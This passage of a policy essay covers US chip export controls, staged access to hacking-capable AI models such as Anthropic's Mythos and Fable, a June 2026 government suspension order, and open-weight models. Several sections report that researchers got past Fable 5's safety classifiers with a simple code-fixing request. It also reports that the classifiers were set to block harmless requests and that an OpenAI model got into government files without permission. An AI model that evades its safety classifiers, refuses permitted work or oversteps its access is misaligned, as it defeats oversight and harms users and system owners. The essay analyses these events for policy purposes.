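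They also had a more immediate worry that Chinese companies were getting chips through other countries. Some had bought them through foreign subsidiaries, and others had rented them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded as the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

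The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, objected to almost everything about the rule. It complained that over twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, were in the middle tier. Checking the rule's list against NATO's 32 members gives 19, but the complaint stands. India and Luxembourg had the same cap, which works out at roughly one H100 for every 14 Luxembourgers and one for every 29,000 Indians. A single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, so buyers would rush to apply early and ask for more than they needed. The association also expected the approval system to favour a few large cloud providers over smaller ones.

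Its broadest objection was that the rule would drive customers to other suppliers, even inferior ones, at a time when Alibaba and Huawei were already expanding in emerging markets. Seven Republican senators made a similar argument in April 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Chipmakers profit from selling more chips, so their forecast about customers deserves some suspicion, but their points about Poland and Luxembourg hold up regardless of that interest.

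In May 2025, amid these protests and others from American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something simpler. Because nobody had to comply with the caps, there is no evidence of whether they would have kept chips from China or led Poland to buy Huawei's. The department issued guidance instead of a new rule. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American law, and that training models for Chinese companies in any data centre should raise suspicion of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

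### Selling to China, and the draft that lasted eight days

The next big change, in January 2026, loosened the controls on China itself. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell China an advanced AI chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but the next generation of chips does not.

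A seller exporting chips to China has to show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. It may ship China at most half as many units of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the White House put a 25% tariff on imports of chips in this performance range at the same time, with exemptions for chips that will stay in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so the tariff applies to them.

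The change applied only to buyers inside China. A Chinese company could now apply for H200s to install in Shanghai, but the bureau would still refuse by default if the same company wanted to install them in Singapore.

By May 2026, Washington had approved almost 880,000 chips for China. If all of them were as powerful as the H200, they would amount to nearly 18 times the three-year cap that the 2025 rule had set for Poland, a NATO ally. At a quarter of that power, they would still amount to more than four times the cap. But none had shipped by then, so the need for an American licence was clearly not the only obstacle.

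Meanwhile the administration was drafting a new worldwide system for chip exports. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the leaked proposal, explains that the system would have sorted buyers by the size of the purchase instead of by country. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks, and bigger projects would have needed approval in advance. A buyer who wanted more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and "matching investment" in American AI.

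The proposal treated France and Kazakhstan alike, which ended the dispute over which countries belonged in which tier but subjected every ally to licensing. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought it could help stop chips leaking to China, but he also said its breadth raised concerns that Washington would use the licences as leverage over allies rather than for security. Bloomberg reported the draft on 5 March. A White House official disowned it, and the government withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of a programme to promote exports of American AI.

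### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the AI Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the plan for a replacement was announced. It mainly targets rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance).

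The threshold applies to all such customers of a data centre combined, and sites that share work over a network are counted together. 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, are enough to cross it, as are 223 B300s or four of Nvidia's current server racks. Because the rule fixes the threshold in TPP, reaching it will take fewer chips with each new generation.

For comparison with the limits in the earlier proposals, the last column of the table gives the estimated time the chips would need to do 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the 2025 rule began to control a model's weights. The estimates assume that all the chips work as one cluster, on 16-bit numbers, at 40% of their peak speed.

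| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: threshold for rented compute | 12 million | 760 | 10½ years |
| 2025 rule: small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | almost 5 years |
| March 2026 draft: top of the lightest tier | 54 million | 3,400 | 2 years 4 months |
| 2025 rule: national cap to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 2 months |
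| 2025 rule: approved middle-tier company, per country, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |
| March 2026 draft: start of the heaviest tier | 10.8 billion | 680,000 | 4 days |

The threshold of 760 H100s is well below what training a frontier model takes, so it also covers smaller projects, such as adapting an existing model or serving one to customers. The bureau exempts only systems that just rank or recommend things, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. It will consider licences for everything else case by case.

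The rule relies mostly on sellers to enforce it. A chip supplier has to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and if the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew about any forbidden use. The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre in Johor that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a licence if it later leases them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies.

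The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. The exemption for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States has limits. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it then rents too much of that data centre to Chinese customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

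The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review (2026), the repeal removes the country tiers, the small-order exception and the controls on model weights, but the bureau kept the provision that gives Washington authority over advanced AI chips made abroad.

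The rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting compute inside the United States, because it covers exports and those chips have not left the country. Its legal basis is also weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The bureau now argues that renting compute has been illegal since 2023 in cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. It also sees signs of a split within the government, because the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) specifies that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text.

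### Smuggling, renting and Huawei

Controls on chips have leaked in two ways. Smuggling is the harder one to measure, because smugglers avoid leaving records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Some countries that the chips may pass through have begun to check for themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

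Renting compute abroad was easier than smuggling chips, and until November companies understood the law to allow it. The controls made it attractive. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips after Washington stopped China from buying them. If Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, as ChinaTalk estimates, closing this route completely would be a substantial loss for them, but most of their compute is already in China and the new rule does not affect it.

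The best evidence that the controls have had an effect is how far behind China's domestic hardware remains. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, while the United States has about 7 times the capacity of China, on Epoch AI's figures for compute supplied since 2022. The wider gap between individual sites matters because a developer training one very large model wants its chips in one place.

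The 7% figure does not show what China would have had without the controls. American companies have also invested far more and would probably be ahead anyway. But Nvidia and AMD applied to sell China about 3.5 million chips, four times as many as Washington approved. Companies usually seek licences on that scale only when customers are interested, so the controls probably explain a good part of the gap.

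Huawei's chips are improving, though, and serious customers now use them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Chinese companies can therefore serve customers on Huawei's chips and keep their better American chips for training. This doesn't yet prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

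### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitutes

Supporters of the controls say they preserve an American lead, and critics say they push China to build its own chips faster. Both can be right, since a policy may slow a rival for years and still leave it stronger later. The Fudan analysis suggests that selling China limited numbers of second-best chips might hold it back with fewer drawbacks than a total ban, by keeping it a long-term follower. This is the most defensible argument for the January 2026 policy.

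Whether selling American chips to China takes sales from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 300 units of compute and Huawei can make only 100. If Washington bans American sales, China has 100 units. If Washington allows sales of 150, China has 250, and Huawei still sells everything it makes and earns as much as it would under a ban. Each American chip would take a sale from Huawei, and with it some of the money for the next generation of factories, only if Huawei could make all 300 units itself.

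Huawei currently seems limited much more by how many chips it can make than by demand for them. The United States also restricts the machines and high-speed memory that Chinese factories need, which directly slows the development of substitutes. As long as those controls hold, the critics' argument is weak, because extra American chips mostly add to China's compute.

The argument that export bans help Chinese chipmakers is stronger for software than for hardware. Developers write programs for the chips they have, and most of the world's AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A Chinese engineer who has Nvidia's H200 chip has little reason to learn Huawei's tools, but an engineer who can't get one has to learn them, and each improvement they make helps the next Huawei customer. A ban therefore builds up a rival software ecosystem even while it keeps the number of rival chips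 low, and that ecosystem will still be there if Huawei's factories catch up.

The critics also predict that third countries will switch to Chinese chips, as the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2025. Few can switch yet, because Huawei does not make enough chips for China, let alone for Brazil and Indonesia. For now, Washington can set strict terms without losing many customers. But it has told the five countries that now need licences that they are a risk, while American companies operating there are not. Those countries have good reason to remember this when Huawei has chips to spare.

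## Giving the strongest models only to vetted partners

Chip controls limit who can build a frontier model but do much less to limit who can use one through an API. Until 2026 American developers largely decided for themselves whom to serve. Then models became very good at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its strongest model to a short list of organisations it had vetted, and by July the US government had become involved in deciding who went on such lists.

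### Why defenders should go first

The case for staged access rests on how long it takes to repair software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never intended, such as reading other people's data or taking over the machine. Someone has to find the mistake, confirm it, tell the people who maintain the program, and write a fix, called a patch. Users then have to install it, which many put off. Anyone else who finds the mistake in the meantime can use it against them. Researchers therefore usually keep the details to themselves for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

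If a model can find thousands of these mistakes, releasing it to everyone on the same day helps attackers more than maintainers, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and can use it at once, while a maintainer has to fix them all. If maintainers get the model some months earlier, they can fix the worst flaws first, and anyone who gets it later will find less to attack.

The repairs also help people who never get the model. wolfSSL, a free encryption library, runs on billions of devices, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's model found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker put up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The patch protects every device that installs it, in any country. A government could in principle give most of the world some benefit from this technology without sharing it.

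But a model that can find software flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit for spying. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have been testing Anthropic's Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. A country without access to the model benefits from the patches, but it has to assume that countries with access can search its systems using a tool it lacks.

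### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. It was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at understanding and changing complex software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven American organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse).

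On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in industries that the first group mostly did not cover, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

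The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists as Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe. Samsung and NATO reportedly joined too, according to 9to5Mac (2026). None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. Anthropic points out that most of the new members provide infrastructure to many other countries. This protects people in those countries, but their governments have no say in which systems are protected first.

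### What the partners found, and what they fixed

Within about a month, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

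In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing a public-relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did find a difference in a related skill. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

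Schneier's other complaint, that hardly anyone had patched the flaws, has held up better. Besides giving the model to partners, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software itself, and it publishes a running count of the results. The figures in Anthropic (2026) cover every Claude model as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
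| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The rows do not form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a published patch protects only those who install it.

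The backlog is also growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the records when the project was nearly five months old. By then Anthropic had reported roughly 2,550 findings, and its dashboard listed 421 as patched. Over roughly the next two months, maintainers received about twelve new reports for every flaw they fixed, and the number of reported but unpatched flaws about doubled, to nearly 4,500. However, some of these reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

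Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found other problems. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The detailed ledger listed 202 fixed findings, but the dashboard showed 421. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity sells a rival source of vulnerability data, but anyone can check these counts against Anthropic's pages.

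People's limited time slows the repair of vulnerabilities. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product to its business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Giving a slightly weaker model to people who own the code may therefore lead to more repairs than using a stronger one to send reports to people who have no time to read them.

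### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials could check it for cybersecurity and national security risks. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

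A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. To leave a margin of safety, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

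Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, then found a way past the safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available, so foreign Glasswing members presumably kept the older Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases.

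The government relented in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this limited release a short-term step.

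Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and that Fable 5 came back the next day. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, a share of its compute for testing, and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

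Glasswing's foreign members waited longest. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

### The security case for the order

The government had more reason for alarm than most of its critics acknowledged. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 used the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Anthropic had already conceded that someone would probably defeat them completely one day. Three days after the release, officials learned that competent researchers had found at least one way past them, but could not yet know how broadly the method worked.

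Officials also knew that their own systems were at risk. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test, Stanciuc reports. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had hardened their defences, perhaps in the next few weeks. This applies the defenders-first argument to the US government itself. A needless pause would also do less harm than waiting too long. Customers would lose a few weeks' use of the model, but if officials waited and the bypass turned out to be serious, nobody could undo the attacks.

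In the event, the bypass was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that, down to its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obviously had an interest in this result. But it named the models, so others could repeat the test, and the government lifted the order within three weeks, once a new classifier blocked the method more than 99% of the time. (The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.)

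Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring such bypasses on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's method would probably have scored low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. It may have scored high on the last two, because by Anthropic's account it was essentially a request to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who heard only that a simple request got past the safeguards could reasonably have feared that the bypass was very dangerous.

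The use of nationality is harder to defend. A foreign passport is a poor guide to who will attack a power station, and the order locked out some of the engineers who could have repaired the safeguards. Transformer's explanation is that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export law because it was available. An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, which fits that explanation. If it is right, the order was more an improvised recall than an attempt to keep AI from foreigners, but the allies had no way to know that.

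### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

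According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered model weights, not models.

The letter also treated API access as an export. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. The November rule on rented chips has the same weakness, because Congress has not passed a law giving the bureau power over remote access.

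The third novelty was the letter's reach. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the department had no precedent for using a power aimed at a few adversaries to cover every foreign person in the world, including Canadians and Britons. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it within days, and Anthropic never challenged it in court.

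Withdrawing the letter left the legal question open, and the government can send another. HSF Kramer says negotiating may get a company faster results than suing. It also notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality. With that information, the company might be able to cut off only foreign users next time.

### What the allies asked for

While the models were down, G7 leaders at Evian discussed a scheme meant for only a limited number of trusted partners, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported for Reuters in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. A diplomat told Bloomberg, in a report that appeared in Al Bayan, that the partners would first have gone through formal vetting to show that they posed no risk to national security.

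French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that Washington turned down one request for a bilateral exemption and that the summit ended without a deal.

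The same argument continued three weeks later at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, though the official agenda barely touched on it, according to Stanciuc. The export controls had ended by then, but Washington still decided which allies could use the models best at hacking. European governments had been asking for Mythos since the spring, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Estonia, which borders Russia, is not among the fourteen countries that the Financial Times named.

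Macron had predicted progress on wider access within weeks, but by early December 2026 the G7 had apparently announced no trusted-partner scheme. Officials may still be discussing one in private, but the partners who have gained access since June seem to have done so through a developer's own programme or bilateral talks with Washington.

The nearest thing to a formal club is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which the United States signed with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power and networks that AI depends on. Although the declaration covers supply chains rather than access to models,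 its membership is notable because France, Germany, Italy and Canada are missing, while Qatar, which has money and energy to offer, is included.

### Britain loses its early look, and gets it back

Britain had the best claim of any ally to be a trusted partner. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Under voluntary agreements, the big developers let it examine their models before release, and they also benefit from its findings.

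On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first, which had never happened with an Anthropic model before. Anthropic had given early access to similar bodies in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model at its release. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back the models they were releasing on 22 September until American authorities had reviewed them.

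A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both can be true if American officials had looked at Astra first, but outsiders could not have inferred the policy from what had happened. The worry behind the policy did have a basis. Business Standard reports that in the same week Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission. But that incident is at least as good a reason to have more testers as it is to support the policy.

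In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change, and said a summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

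Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security, with plans to exchange information and staff and perhaps to test models together, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Shared expertise makes the two countries more useful to American developers, but both still depend on those developers, and on Washington, to provide the models.

### Who chooses the partners, and by what rules

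Anthropic itself chose the Glasswing partners in April. By mid-July, the government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was not.

Anthropic has published a rough criterion for choosing partners, based on the damage that an attack on a partner's code could do. The government has published none. It finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information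 on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the large AI companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Would-be partners also seem to lack information, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a published list of partners would show attackers whom to target, and a detailed account of what worries the testers would help them too. But a government can publish the conditions that a partner must meet without revealing either. A Polish bank or an Indian grid operator could then find out what to fix, apply, and complain if it met the conditions but was still refused. Without published conditions, an official can grant or withhold access for any reason, including a trade dispute.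 That discretion gives the United States power over its allies, whether or not anyone in Washington intended it.

By November 2026, Anthropic's own arrangement had moved closer to an ordinary application process. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. The safeguards seem to leave most of the model's value intact. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This restriction is much narrower than the June order because it withholds a few dangerous abilities and lets the rest spread.

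### How long the head start lasts

On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. It may be even shorter if, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the best Chinese models trail by six and a half months. Counting from 7 April, that lag would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview in late October, though the lag is an average over many skills and Chinese models may be further behind at hacking. The dashboard count of 2 November, when seven in eight reported flaws were unpatched, is therefore a fair picture of how much open-source repair gets done during one head start.

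The price of the capability is also falling. After using up their credits, Glasswing members paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, starts at $8.

Defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models, because repairing the flaws that one model finds may not make software safe from its successor. A few months after one model had searched Mozilla's Firefox, the next found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities, though some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search.

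Staged access probably gives defenders a real advantage, then, but the number of people doing repairs limits it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools, and Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Adding members means more repairs but also a greater chance that one of them misuses the model or loses control of its account. Excluding trustworthy foreigners mostly reduces repairs rather than risk. Americans run foreign software too, so some of the flaws that French or Korean maintainers miss will be in American systems.

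### Whether a sudden cutoff costs trust

Macron's claim that nobody will buy AI that someone can switch off is too strong for most buyers. In an invented example, a company gets 100 units of value a day from the best American model and would get 85 from a domestic one. If Washington cut the company off for 19 days every year and it had no fallback, its average would drop to about 95, so it would still be better off buying American. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, so most of them lost less than the company in this example.

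So far buyers have mostly hedged rather than left. Macron promised more money for French AI as insurance. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of American models. According to Clubic, over 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order. It would take sales figures to show a real loss of foreign customers, and Fable 5 came back so quickly that there may have been little to measure.

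Averages are the wrong measure for a defence ministry or a power grid, because they need the model most during a crisis. That is also when Washington is most likely to want to keep it in the United States while American agencies repair their own systems, which was the reason the official gave in June.

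## Publishing model weights for anyone to use

The June order that switched off Fable 5 had no effect on anyone running a model they had already downloaded. Publishing weights is the strongest form of diffusion because nobody can recall them. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or block their requests or raise the price. They can also retrain it. For example, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the American company Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

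An organisation that runs a model on its own computers also keeps the records of its use. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. When a hospital runs a downloaded model in-house, no outside company has such records for anyone to demand.

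### The chips a free model needs

Small open-weight models run on ordinary equipment. The Atlantic Council describes laptops due on sale in autumn 2026 with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The strongest open models are far bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, those parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs about ten Nvidia H200 chips to hold the model, and more to serve many people at once. Large Chinese models often use only a small part of their network for each task, which reduces computation, but the whole model must still fit in memory.

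Most people who want a model of that size therefore rent it from a host. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI compete to do so, which pushes prices toward the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A host can cut off a customer, but the customer can then take the same model to another host, in another country if necessary. This is an improvement on ordinary API access, where only the owner and its chosen partners can supply the model. But running the model still requires chips, and a government that cannot buy or rent enough of them gains little from being able to download a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for free.

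### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by how many months ago a closed model first matched today's best open model. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute measures hacking separately, with tasks such as finding software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. On those tasks the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten in 2025, the Manhattan Institute reports.

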